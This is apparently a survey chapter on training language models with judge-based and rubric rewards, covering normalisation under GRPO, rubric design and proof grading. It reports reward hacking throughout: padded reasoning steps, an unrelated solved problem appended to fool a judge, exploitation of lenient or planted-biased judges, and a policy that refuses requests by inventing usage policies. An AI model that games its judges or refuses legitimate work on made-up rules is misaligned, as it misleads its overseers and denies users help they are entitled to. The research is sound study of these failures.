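The bonus did no obvious harm to the 1.7-billion-parameter model, which averaged 25.5% over four benchmarks without a bonus, 26.0% with a random one and about 27.5% with either of the real ones. Results for the 4-billion-parameter model were mixed. On the 30 competition problems used for training, it scored 60.0% without a bonus and 55.3% or 52.7% with one, though it scored higher with a bonus on some other benchmarks. With so few training problems and only two passes over them, these results can't show whether longer training would lead to a collapse.

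### Changing the normalisation

Several changes to the algorithm keep w from cancelling. The table applies them to the two groups of eight attempts from the start of this section. It shows the judge's effect on the advantages in the all-fail group as a percentage of the success reward's effect in the evenly split group.

| Method | w = 0.1 | w = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 100% | 100% |
| Subtract the group mean only | 4% | 0.4% |
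| Subtract the group mean, divide by the batch's standard deviation | 4% | 0.4% |
| Drop uniform groups | 0% | 0% |
| Normalise each reward separately | 10% | 1% |

**Subtracting only the mean** is the simplest remedy. RLOO does this, apart from a constant factor, and so does Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO. The average update then follows the average reward, so training makes the trade-off between success and judged quality that w implies. But learning on hard problems is slower. When one attempt in eight succeeds, the size of the update falls from 0.33 to 0.11, compared with a fall from 0.5 to 0.25 when half succeed. Bay and Yearick simulated this with 6,000 success probabilities in place of a language model. After 150 steps, the hardest quarter of the problems had an average success rate of 0.99 with division by the standard deviation and 0.88 without it.

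Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, a small reward stays small even when the designer needs the policy to learn it. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to call software tools, with a reward of −3 to 3 for a correct call and 0 or 1 for the right format. Averaged over five runs, 76% of outputs had the right format after training with standard GRPO, and the accuracy of the calls was 30.2%. Without the division, no outputs had the right format, and accuracy was 29.3%. Liu and colleagues conclude that dropping the division can make training unstable. The difference in scale may also have contributed, since the correctness reward had six times the range of the format reward.

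Mean subtraction has another limit if the judge compares attempts with each other. Suppose J is the share of the other attempts that an attempt beats. The average J in a group is then always one half, so a policy can raise its average reward only by solving more problems. But Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that the update still favours attempts that win these comparisons. In groups of eight, this preference is 8/7 as strong as it would be without mean subtraction. The judge's weight no longer cancels, but training still doesn't follow the average reward.

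Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch keeps the updates at a steady size, and successes on other problems keep the judge's share small. This protection disappears if every attempt in the batch fails, because the standard deviation is then proportional to the judge weight w again, so it is weakest at the start of training on very hard problems. The evidence for this protection in Wang's study comes from one pair of runs.

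**Dropping uniform groups**, those whose success rewards are all equal, is part of an algorithm called DAPO, which samples new problems to replace them. The program has to check the success rewards rather than the total rewards, since the judge's scores almost always make the totals differ. Dropping all-fail groups removes the judge's influence over them, along with any help it might have given there. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, dropping and replacing uniform groups led to the fastest progress on the hardest problems but required 3.5 times as many samples. Wang dropped the all-fail groups without replacing them, which discarded between 23% and 77% of the samples at each step.

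Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, had the opposite concern, that the policy learns nothing from groups in which every attempt gets the same reward. They train a model to operate phone apps, and they add two imaginary attempts with rewards of 0 and 1 to each group before computing its mean and standard deviation. In the all-fail example with w = 0.1, this step alone would give advantages of −0.39 and −0.25. Every failure would become less likely, but the better-rated ones would be discouraged less, which is close to what the recipe intends. The imaginary attempts keep the standard deviation above 0.22 in groups of eight, so w can't cancel out of the advantages. In their tests, this step raised success on deliberately misleading screens from 78.3% to 79.3% and lowered it on ordinary ones from 64.4% to 63.8%. Their rewards came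 from rules, so nobody has yet shown how well the method works with a judge.

### Normalising each reward separately

GDPO normalises each reward within its group and takes a weighted sum of the results, as Zhao and colleagues do in the film-trailer experiment. GDPO then normalises the sums over the whole batch.

Liu and colleagues designed GDPO to preserve information that GRPO loses. Suppose two attempts are each scored on two rewards of 0 or 1, and the second attempt earns neither. GRPO's advantages are ±0.71 whether the first attempt earns one reward or both. GDPO's are ±0.71 for one reward and ±1.41 for both, before the batch step. In the tool-calling experiment, GDPO raised call accuracy from GRPO's 30.2% to 32.8% and the share of correctly formatted outputs from 76% to 81%.

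With separate normalisation, w no longer cancels, but the size of the gap between the judge's scores still does. The judge's part therefore has the same strength however little the attempts differ, in both mixed and all-fail groups. Wang suggests that this is why separate normalisation did worse than subtracting the mean, even though the prediction reward contributed less to the advantages. A second run looked better during training, at 42.2%, but scored only 32.1% in the 140 games, compared with 40.7% for its baseline. The two studies don't really conflict, because the format reward in Liu and colleagues' experiment was for something the model needed to learn and Wang's prediction reward wasn't.

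Even with GDPO, adjusting the weight is an unreliable way to prioritize success. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. With either algorithm, lowering the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often the model exceeded the limit on AIME problems. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. Cancellation can't fully explain this, because GDPO's weights don't cancel. Liu and colleagues think the model concentrates on whichever reward is easier to earn.

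Giving the length reward only for correct answers raised accuracy on AIME from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% with GDPO. The model had scored 55.4% before training, so only GDPO with the conditional reward improved on it. However, the conditional reward also increased the share of answers over the length limit under GDPO from 0.2% to 12.3%.

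## What happens when models are trained on a judge's partial credit?

When a designer normalises the success reward and the judge's score separately, the judge weight no longer cancels. Zhao and colleagues trained their film-trailer model this way, and with a fixed weight, the judge's scores kept rising while the model finished fewer and fewer of its tasks. Cancellation can't explain that failure, so a judge's partial credit must be able to harm a policy in other ways too.

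### Editing film trailers

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model that can look at images and run editing tools. They built 797 tasks from 49 films and their released trailers, and set aside 81 tasks from six of the films for testing. Depending on the task, the model must choose shots, put shots in order, set where each shot starts and ends, or add sound and transitions. Adding sound and transitions took the untrained model 87 turns on average, compared with 15 to 22 for the other task types. A turn is one response, which may include several tool calls. Every attempt stops after at most 100 turns, and an attempt that leaves no valid output file gets an outcome score of zero.

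The outcome score can take any value from 0 to 1, so it is not a binary success reward. A program scores the choice and order of shots by comparing them with the real trailer. For start and end points, the program's comparison counts for 40% of the score and a judge's opinion for 60%. For sound and transitions, the score depends entirely on the judge's opinion.

A different judge gave each turn +1 for new and relevant information, a verified correction or real progress on the edit; 0 for routine operations; and −1 for errors. This judge read the model's actions and tool output but not its private reasoning. The training algorithm compared each turn's score with the scores for the same turn number in other attempts at the task, normalised the result, multiplied it by w and added it to the outcome advantage. At w = 0.5, a heavy weight, the judge's part of the advantage was typically half the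 size of the outcome part.

Each training run lasted 50 updates. The table gives average scores on the test tasks, with four attempts per task.

| Training | Choosing shots | Ordering shots | Start and end points | Sound and transitions | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 |
| Outcome only | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 |
| w fixed at 0.5 | 0.482 | about 0.46 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 |
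| w reduced from 0.5 to 0 | 0.804 | 0.552 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 |

Training with the fixed weight made the model worse at choosing shots. Its score of 0.482 is about what it would get by selecting every available shot (0.478). The outcome score began to fall after update 30, while the judge's scores kept rising.

The fixed-weight policy learned to work for longer, averaging 82 turns and 166 tool calls per attempt, compared with 45 and 52 for the policy trained on outcomes alone. It ran out of turns or another budget in 44.1% of attempts, compared with 0.3% for the other policy. Late in training, it kept gathering evidence and often stopped before submitting anything.

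The scoring rules probably encouraged this. Looking at new footage could earn +1 turn after turn, while a valid output file earned nothing by itself. An attempt that was saving its answer at turn 40 could therefore score lower than one still examining footage at that point. The rule against redundant work was also easy to avoid, because it applied only if the model ran the identical command three turns in a row and got the same output.

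On sound and transitions, however, even the fixed weight did better than outcomes alone (0.239 against 0.201). An outcome reward gives every turn in an attempt the same credit, which works badly if the attempt mixes good and bad turns. The judge rated 17% of the untrained model's turns on these tasks good and 36% bad, while on the other tasks good turns outnumbered bad ones by more than three to one. The longest tasks also left less room to waste turns. The fixed weight raised the average on them from 65 turns to 85, compared with 32 to 85 on ordering shots.

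The best overall result, 0.447, needs some caution because nearly nine tenths of its lead over outcome-only training comes from sound and transitions, the one type of task that no program scores. For these tasks, the same judge supplied the outcome reward in training and the marks in the final test, so part of the gain could come from a better fit to that judge's preferences. This is less likely because the outcome-only policy was trained on the same judge's marks and could have exploited them too. On the other three types of task, the two policies performed about equally well.

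### Reducing the weight during training

Zhao and colleagues kept w at 0.5 for 20 updates and then lowered it along a steep curve,

w = 0.5 × (1 − (u − 20)/10)³

where u is the number of the update. By update 25 the weight was down to about 0.06, and from update 30 only the outcome counted. The idea is that the judge teaches useful habits early on, and the outcome score then corrects any excess.

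The habits lasted. The final policy looked at 130 images per attempt, compared with 84 for the outcome-only policy, and wrote about two thirds more reasoning per turn. It ran out of budget in 6.2% of attempts, far less often than the policy trained with the fixed weight.

It is less clear how a designer should choose the schedule. Zhao and colleagues picked updates 20 to 30 after seeing the fixed-weight run go wrong, and a designer without such a run would have to guess. In the dark-room experiments, lowering the weight of the prediction reward to zero helped only if the weight reached zero before the decline began. Here the weight reached zero about when the fixed-weight run's outcome scores started to fall. A schedule that ended ten updates later might have worked much less well, but no run tested one. The reduced-weight run also started from the fixed-weight run's state after update 20.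 Each result comes from a single training run.

DeepSeek did the opposite with R1, using learned scores only near the end of training. A judge used early can help a policy find its first good attempts, while one used late can improve the style of a policy that already solves its problems.

### Padded steps and borrowed problems

The policy in the trailer experiment wasted turns but didn't obviously deceive the judge. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, saw clearer deception when they trained a model with seven billion parameters on mathematics problems. They used no answer key. A judge with 14 billion parameters marked each step as correct or incorrect and then gave a verdict on the whole solution. One of their rewards was

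R = 0.4 × (share of steps marked correct) + 0.6 × (verdict)

where the verdict is 1 or 0. The policy learned to split its work into more steps. In one example, a problem that took 19 steps after 80 updates took 39 after 270, with simple additions spread over several steps.

Padding raises the reward because each mistake becomes a smaller share of the steps. One step marked wrong out of 19 lowers the reward by 0.4/19, or about 0.021, while one out of 39 lowers it by about 0.010. Even this small difference can affect training. If all 16 attempts at a problem get the same verdict, their rewards differ only by the share of correct steps, and GRPO magnifies the difference when it divides by the standard deviation. Of the four rewards that Rahman and colleagues compared, this one led to the worst test results. Padding also illustrates a more general problem with scoring a model's written reasoning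 during training, which is that the reasoning can become weaker evidence of how the model works.

Another of their rewards divided each step's credit by the number of steps. The policy trained on it did the opposite and put its whole solution into a single step.

A reward based only on the judge's verdict could also be exploited. Rahman and colleagues initially set no rules for the answer's format, and the policy learned to attempt the given problem and then add an unrelated problem that it could already solve, with its solution. The judge graded the added problem and gave full credit. With the two judges that graded individual steps, the training reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 updates, while accuracy on the test problems fell to nearly zero. A third judge, which gave only a verdict, seemed to work until about update 400 and then failed suddenly, so a shorter experiment would have missed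 the failure.

Simple rules requiring a solution to contain exactly one answer, with nothing after it, stopped the trick. Under these rules, a policy trained on the verdict of a judge that explained each mark averaged 47.4% over six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a policy trained with an ordinary check against the right answers. The lead is about the same, 45.2% to 41.4%, when the averages cover 16 solutions per problem, so it isn't an accident of sampling, though each policy comes from one training run.

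Surprisingly, a judge without the answers can train a model better than the answers themselves can, possibly because it rejects right answers with bad working, as the veto in *PRIME* did. The quality of the judge mattered a lot, since a version that marked steps without explaining its marks reached only 44.1%.

### Checking the judge with better judges

In rubric-based training, the whole reward is partial credit. Each prompt comes with a list of criteria, a judge decides which ones the answer meets, and the reward is their weighted share of the total. There is no separate success reward, so researchers need another way to tell whether a rising score means better answers.

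In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three stronger models marked the same answers against the same criteria as the judges. The strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both subjects, and the weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

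Every 25 updates, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the policy had just started to get credit and measured the share of these credits that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

Some of the rise could occur without any gaming, because random errors by the judge make up a larger share of new credits when real improvement slows. But the policy trained with the weak judge also got worse on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. Its score peaked at update 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by update 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving there at the end.

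Most of the judges' mistakes were too lenient. They gave credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer covered only some of them, inferred a claim the answer never made, or accepted something on the right topic in place of the specific point. These three kinds of error were about equally common. The weak judge made roughly seven times as many as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions.

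In an example from *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026), a patient asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent and whether this varies by region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

To measure this, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had another model delete everything the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0% of the edited answers, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8%. When only general remarks were deleted, the judges kept 93.1% and 95.0% of the credits, respectively. Removing the required content therefore made surprisingly little difference to the marks.

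One such mistake can reverse an update. If an attempt deserves 0.4 in a group that averages 0.5, training should make it less likely. But if the judge gives it 0.2 too much, its score rises to 0.6, above the average, and training makes it more likely instead.

### When the criteria are incomplete

A more accurate judge can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained medical model with the one trained using the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them.

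On a scale from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics was on criteria that an answer meets by including something, such as a fact or a warning. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways an answer could be wrong or bloated. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues present the link between the rubrics and these changes as a correlation, since they didn't retrain the model with better-balanced rubrics.

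### Planting a flaw in the judge

Real judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore introduced biases of their own choosing. One judge scored answers normally, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 whenever it found a particular feature, such as a stock phrase or the model praising its own answer. The researchers used the normal score to measure quality.

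They trained a model with four billion parameters on eight combinations of bias and dataset. In six of them, the policy learned to collect the bonus while the normal score levelled off or fell. This started between updates 68 and 478. It started sooner if the feature tended to appear in good answers from the beginning, presumably because training on quality then also made the feature more common. In the other two combinations, the feature was rare for that kind of task and the policy never learned to use it.

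The harm could be large. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Training without a planted bias raised the score to 47.4, while training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it from 42.8 to 36.1.

Wang and colleagues also varied the size of the bonus, the closest these studies come to varying w. When they cut it from 1.0 to 0.3, a stock phrase in medical answers started to spread at update 133 instead of 70, and a particular layout in another dataset at update 316 instead of 262. Once the policy began exploiting the flaw, the habit spread at a similar speed with either bonus. The smaller weight delayed the problem but didn't prevent it. The experiment doesn't cover weights below 0.3, which could delay the problem past the end of a short training run.

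### Remedies for rubric rewards

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) reasoned that a policy can most easily exploit a criterion that counts at every update. They therefore removed a random selection of criteria from the reward at each update, using the same selection for all attempts at a prompt so that the scores stayed comparable. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in training, while a stronger judge, which costs twenty times as much per token, marked answers to separate test questions every 20 updates.

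Without the remedy, the stronger judge's score for answers to medical questions peaked at 31.2% around update 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. By then, every answer reached the length limit, and much of the text was repeated headings and placeholder lists.

The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the model with eight billion parameters. The late scores are averages over updates 400 to 600.

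| Criteria removed | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Removing criteria made the decline smaller but didn't stop it. In both subjects, ending training at the peak would have produced a better model than any of the late ones. Removing similar criteria together helped somewhat more, because a near-duplicate otherwise goes on rewarding the same trick. Removing about 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than removing none. Yang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the criteria on which attempts differed most, but the late score in medicine dropped to 27.0, possibly because these are the criteria that the policy is just learning to exploit.

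Stopping training at the right moment requires a signal other than the training reward. Mahmoud and colleagues propose one that doesn't need a second judge. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. When the policy stops learning to meet the rubric's criteria, this measure stops improving. In all four of their main runs, the measure peaked within 100 updates of the peak in the panel's score.

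Fan and Yoon's judge scores whether an answer satisfies a criterion, whether it contains the required content, and whether evidence supports it, then gives the answer only the lowest of these scores. A small separate model also has to answer factual questions using only the policy's text. Compared with training on an ordinary rubric judge, the full method raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, by 6 to 20 points, depending on the model. Gains on a harder part of HealthBench were around 3 points. The method also rewrites and reweights the criteria during training, so the stricter scoring may explain only part of these gains.

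### Judges that reason before scoring

If weak judges are the problem, having them reason before they score might solve it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this on general chatbot requests in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They treated the scores of a large model, GPT-OSS-120B, as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to reproduce them. Some smaller judges gave a score from 0 to 9 immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first. The researchers then trained policies on each judge's scores for up to 1,200 updates.

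The judges that didn't reason failed in the familiar way. Their scores for the policy went up, but after a while the large model's scores went down. Policies trained with reasoning judges got very high scores from the large model as well, which would count as success by the measure used in the rubric studies.

When the researchers read the answers, they found that the best-scoring policy had learned to refuse requests. It wrote that a request broke the usage policy, made up a usage policy to fit the request, and added that its refusal was appropriate. The small judge it trained with, the large model, and GPT-4.1, the default judge for the public benchmark Arena-Hard, all gave high scores to these answers. On that benchmark's creative writing tasks, a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. The judges' instructions already included a rule against answers written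 to trick them.

These results limit what we can learn from a second judge. If its scores fall while the training judge's scores rise, something has gone wrong. If both rise, someone has to read a sample of the answers to find out whether they are better or the policy has found a trick that works on both judges.

Ordinary tests of judges didn't predict any of this. After training, the judges with and without reasoning agreed with the large model almost equally well on a fixed set of answers, but a policy's answers become less like that set as it trains. The reasoning judges produced the high-scoring policies only when they had learned from the large model's written reasoning as well as its scores. Giving the judges without reasoning a rubric written by the large model didn't close the gap.

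### When judged rewards have helped

Several experiments in earlier sections raised accuracy without obvious gaming. They used the thinking reward, the veto on flawed reasoning, or step scores to select attempts or rank the failures in all-fail groups. The Stanford sweep of judge weights found no gaming either.

The clearest difference is that all of these had a separate check of the final answer. With the thinking reward, the veto and the selection method, a wrong answer never earned more than a right one. In the mathematics, rubric and chatbot experiments, the judge's score was the whole reward. A model that appends a solved problem would gain little if a program compared its answer with the right one for the original problem. So this section's experiments show what a policy can learn from a judge, but they probably exaggerate the danger of adding a judge's score to a success reward.

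A verifier isn't enough by itself, though. The blended reward that Ye and colleagues tested also checked the answer, but it still did worse than the answer reward alone. It put much more weight on the judge's score than the Stanford sweep did, and it gave credit for good-looking steps even when the answer was wrong.

A short training run without visible gaming is weak evidence about a longer run with the same reward. The Stanford runs lasted 100 updates. In this section's experiments, the stronger judge's scores began to fall after about 200 to 240 updates, the planted biases took hold after 68 to 478, and the verdict-only judge in the mathematics experiment worked for about 400. Updates differ in size between studies, so these counts are only roughly comparable.

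Stronger judges helped nearly everywhere. They reduced undeserved credit in the rubric experiments, and in mathematics the judge that explained its marks was the only one that clearly beat an answer check. But a stronger judge mainly reduces ordinary grading errors. Stronger judges didn't make up for criteria missing from the rubric, and the policy that learned to refuse requests fooled models much larger than the judge that had trained it.

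The trailer experiment suggests that a judge helps most when attempts are long and mix good and bad moves. The outcome of such attempts also gives the least information about which moves were good. On the shorter trailer tasks, outcome rewards had already produced most of the available gain, and training on the judge's scores mainly made the model take longer.

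## What can be rewarded when no program can check success?

No simple program can check an essay, medical advice or a proof written in ordinary English. For such tasks the judge has to decide what counts as success, so its mistakes affect the main reward rather than just a small addition to it.

A judge can give a single yes-or-no verdict, a grade such as 7 out of 10, or a yes or no for each criterion of a rubric, as in the previous section. A single verdict is easy to interpret, but GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt gets the same verdict. A grade separates more attempts, though a 7 may not represent the same quality each time. With a rubric, each question is narrow, and the answers still add up to a graded score.

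### One essential criterion among five

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a medical question that shows what can go wrong when a program adds up points. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg patient with severely acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer is to give only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky.

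A simplified rubric might have five criteria. The essential one is that the answer recommends about 150 mEq. The other four are that it names the formula, shows the calculation, uses the patient's data and explains the test results. Answer X recommends the full 780 mEq but meets the other four criteria. Answer Y recommends 150 mEq and meets two of the other four.

| Scoring rule | X: wrong dose | Y: right dose |
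|---|---|---|
| Five equal weights | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Essential criterion 1.0, others 0.7 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Essential criterion 5, others 1 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| At most 0.3 without the essential criterion | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Veto: nothing without the essential criterion | 0 | 0.60 |

With equal weights, the dangerous answer, X, scores higher. It also scores higher in the second row, which uses the weights that Gunjal and colleagues give to essential and important criteria. An answer with the right dose is certain to score above one with the wrong dose only if the dose criterion weighs more than all the other criteria combined.

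A veto does this most firmly, but it also makes the judge's opinion on one question decisive. If the policy rarely gets the dose right, most groups contain only zeros and provide no learning signal. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) therefore uses a slightly more lenient veto. The judge grades each criterion, and an answer loses its whole reward if it clearly fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. *CARE* (2026) uses the veto only for rules against reward hacking. For questions about images, *V-Rubrics* (2026) combines a veto for confirmed errors with a separate reward of 0 or 1 for the final answer.

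*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) proposes grouping criteria and awarding a group's points only if the answer meets every criterion in the group. Suppose a policy meets each of two easy criteria 90% of the time and a hard one 20% of the time, independently. It earns the group's points with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.162. Improving by 10 percentage points on the hard criterion raises this probability by 0.081, while the same improvement on an easy one raises it by only 0.018. If each criterion instead carried an equal share of the points, both improvements would add the same expected reward, and the policy would probably improve on the easy criteria first.

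### What rubrics add

Gunjal and colleagues had language models use reference answers to write rubrics for about 40,000 medical and science questions. They then trained a seven-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In one version, the judge checked each criterion and a program computed the weighted sum. In another, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single grade from 1 to 10, which worked better overall.

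This version achieved relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond over a judge that graded answers without a rubric or reference answer. GPT-4o-mini also marked the HealthBench answers, so the policy may partly have learned to produce answers that this judge scores highly. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more convincing because that benchmark is a multiple-choice science test.

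A further experiment used HealthBench questions for training and a separate 1,000 for testing. It helps to show where the improvement comes from.

| What the judge had in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Question and answer only | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

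A reference answer alone accounts for nearly 8 of the 12 points between the worst and best judged rewards, and turning it into a rubric adds about 4 more.

In another test, removing the labels that mark criteria as essential or optional surprisingly raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%. This result doesn't make answer X harmless. HealthBench also adds up points, so its average score can obscure a serious error in an otherwise thorough answer. Policies can learn to exploit rubrics too, as the previous section described.

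A reference answer can replace the judge. *P2S* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues) rewards reasoning that leads the policy to assign a higher probability to the rest of a good solution. It uses this reward only if no attempt in the group gets the right answer, much as *VeriGate* uses step scores.

### Turning comments into yes-or-no principles

People often disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4 on a five-point scale. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025; also at ICLR 2026) therefore turns written feedback into yes-or-no statements about particular principles. If a reviewer complains that code has no comments, the statement might be "includes inline comments: no".

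A language model extracted about 1.2 million such statements from people's comments on chatbot answers. The researchers kept about 100,000, using only principles that all of an answer's reviewers had raised in similar words. They also discarded the 13.8% that the model had labelled "partially", because the label could mean 25% or 75%. Removing these makes the training data cleaner, but the finished reward model will still be given answers that partly satisfy a principle.

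For those answers, the reward isn't really binary. The reward model estimates the probability of "yes", and the reward is

log P(yes) − log P(no)

A 60% probability of "yes" gives a reward of about 0.4, 90% gives 2.2 and 99% gives 4.6. So although the question has two possible answers, a policy can keep raising its reward by making the model more certain of a "yes".

On RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better answer, a standard reward model trained on comparisons between answers scored 78.5. A model trained on yes-or-no verdicts about helpfulness alone scored 79.9, and one trained on many principles scored 83.6. Most of the improvement seems to come from specifying which quality to judge.

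Wang and colleagues then trained the language model Qwen3-32B on these rewards. Its score on Arena Hard v2, a chatbot benchmark, rose from 44.0 to 55.6, compared with 47.5 after training with the standard reward model. But the judge in this experiment reasoned before giving its verdict and the standard reward model didn't, so the binary format may explain little of the difference.

### HERO: ranking within the verifier's groups

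For some tasks, a program can check answers but rejects many correct ones. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tested checkers on mathematics problems whose answers can take many forms. The best program accepted no wrong answers but rejected 32% of the right ones. A reward model with a low pass mark accepted 92% of the right answers but 46% of the wrong ones.

Their method, HERO, lets the program sort the attempts into accepted and rejected, and uses the reward model only to rank attempts within each group. Let q be an attempt's score from the reward model. HERO first rescales it to

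u = (q − lowest q) / (highest q − lowest q + ε)

where the lowest and highest scores come from attempts at the same problem with the same verdict, and ε is a tiny constant, as before. The reward is then

rejected: R = −α + 2αu

accepted: R = 1 − β + 2βu

With α and β both at 0.05, rejected attempts get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted attempts get rewards between 0.95 and 1.05. Three rejected attempts with scores of 2, 3 and 6 would get −0.05, −0.025 and 0.05. An accepted attempt always gets a higher reward than a rejected one if α + β is below 1.

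The table gives average scores for Qwen3-4B-Base. On the tests that are hard to check, GPT-4o compared the answers with reference answers.

| Training problems | Test problems | Reward model only | Verifier only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy to check | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
| Easy to check | Hard to check | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | Easy to check | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 |
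| Hard to check | Hard to check | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| Mixed | Easy to check | 55.1 | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| Mixed | Hard to check | 54.0 | 58.9 | 64.1 |

HERO did best in all six comparisons. Ranking the rejected attempts mattered more than ranking the accepted ones, perhaps because some of those rejected attempts are correct. Using a reward model ten times larger did not clearly improve the results.

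The ranges limit the reward model less than they seem to. If every attempt at a problem fails the program's check, α cancels in GRPO, as a judge weight does, and the reward model's scores alone determine the update.

HERO also multiplies all the rewards for a problem by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which is larger when the reward model's scores vary more. GRPO's normalisation would cancel this factor too, so it can only have an effect if the code applies it after normalisation, as Tao and colleagues' term "advantage reweighting" suggests.

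### Grading written proofs

Many proof problems have no final answer to check, only an argument. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to grade proofs, then used its grades to train a model that writes them. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a generally sound proof with minor errors or omissions gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw gets 0.

Mathematicians graded a first set of proofs, and the grading model's reward was 1 minus the distance between its grade and theirs. The model could still earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right grade and inventing the faults it listed. The researchers therefore had mathematicians mark the grading model's reports, and trained a second model on those marks. The second model checked whether the faults existed and justified the grade, and the grading model's reward was multiplied by the second model's mark.

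The average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades stayed as accurate as before. The second model measured this quality, so part of the increase may only mean that the grader had learned to write reports that the second model scores highly. In the last two rounds of training, the two models labelled new proofs without human graders. They gave a proof a low grade only if the second model confirmed several reports of a fault. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgement.

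The proof-writing model also has to assess its own proof. If the format is right, its reward is

R = 0.76P + 0.24A

P is the proof's grade. A is 1 minus the difference between that grade and the grade the model gave its own proof, all multiplied by the second model's mark for the written self-assessment. The table assumes the self-assessment gets full marks.

| Actual grade | Model's own grade | Reward |
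|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

This satisfies the ordering condition, since moving up one grade is worth 0.38 and the whole self-assessment only 0.24.

A model still has reason to try, despite the 0.24 reward for admitting failure. If a real try produces a perfect proof with probability p and a worthless one otherwise, even a model that always gives itself 0 would earn 0.76p + 0.24(1 − p) = 0.24 + 0.52p on average, which is more than the 0.24 it would get by giving up.

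The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Human experts marked these proofs, so the results don't depend on the grader's scores. The model needed a large search to produce them, with 64 candidate proofs per problem, 64 assessments of each and up to 16 rounds of revision. The experiment didn't compare partial credit with a yes-or-no grade, so it shows that partial credit can work for proofs but not that it works better.

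### Finer marks and machine-checked proofs

*QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) uses the 0-to-7 scale of mathematics competitions to train a model with only four billion parameters. For each problem, Gemini 3 Pro writes a marking scheme that gives points for intermediate results and lists claims that earn nothing. Like the bicarbonate table, the scheme can also cap the total, for example at 5 points if a key step is missing. The model scored 40% on IMO-ProofBench, a set of olympiad-style proof problems, and 57% when it could use up to two million tokens per problem. It had first learned to imitate proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, so these scores don't measure the effect of the marking schemes alone.

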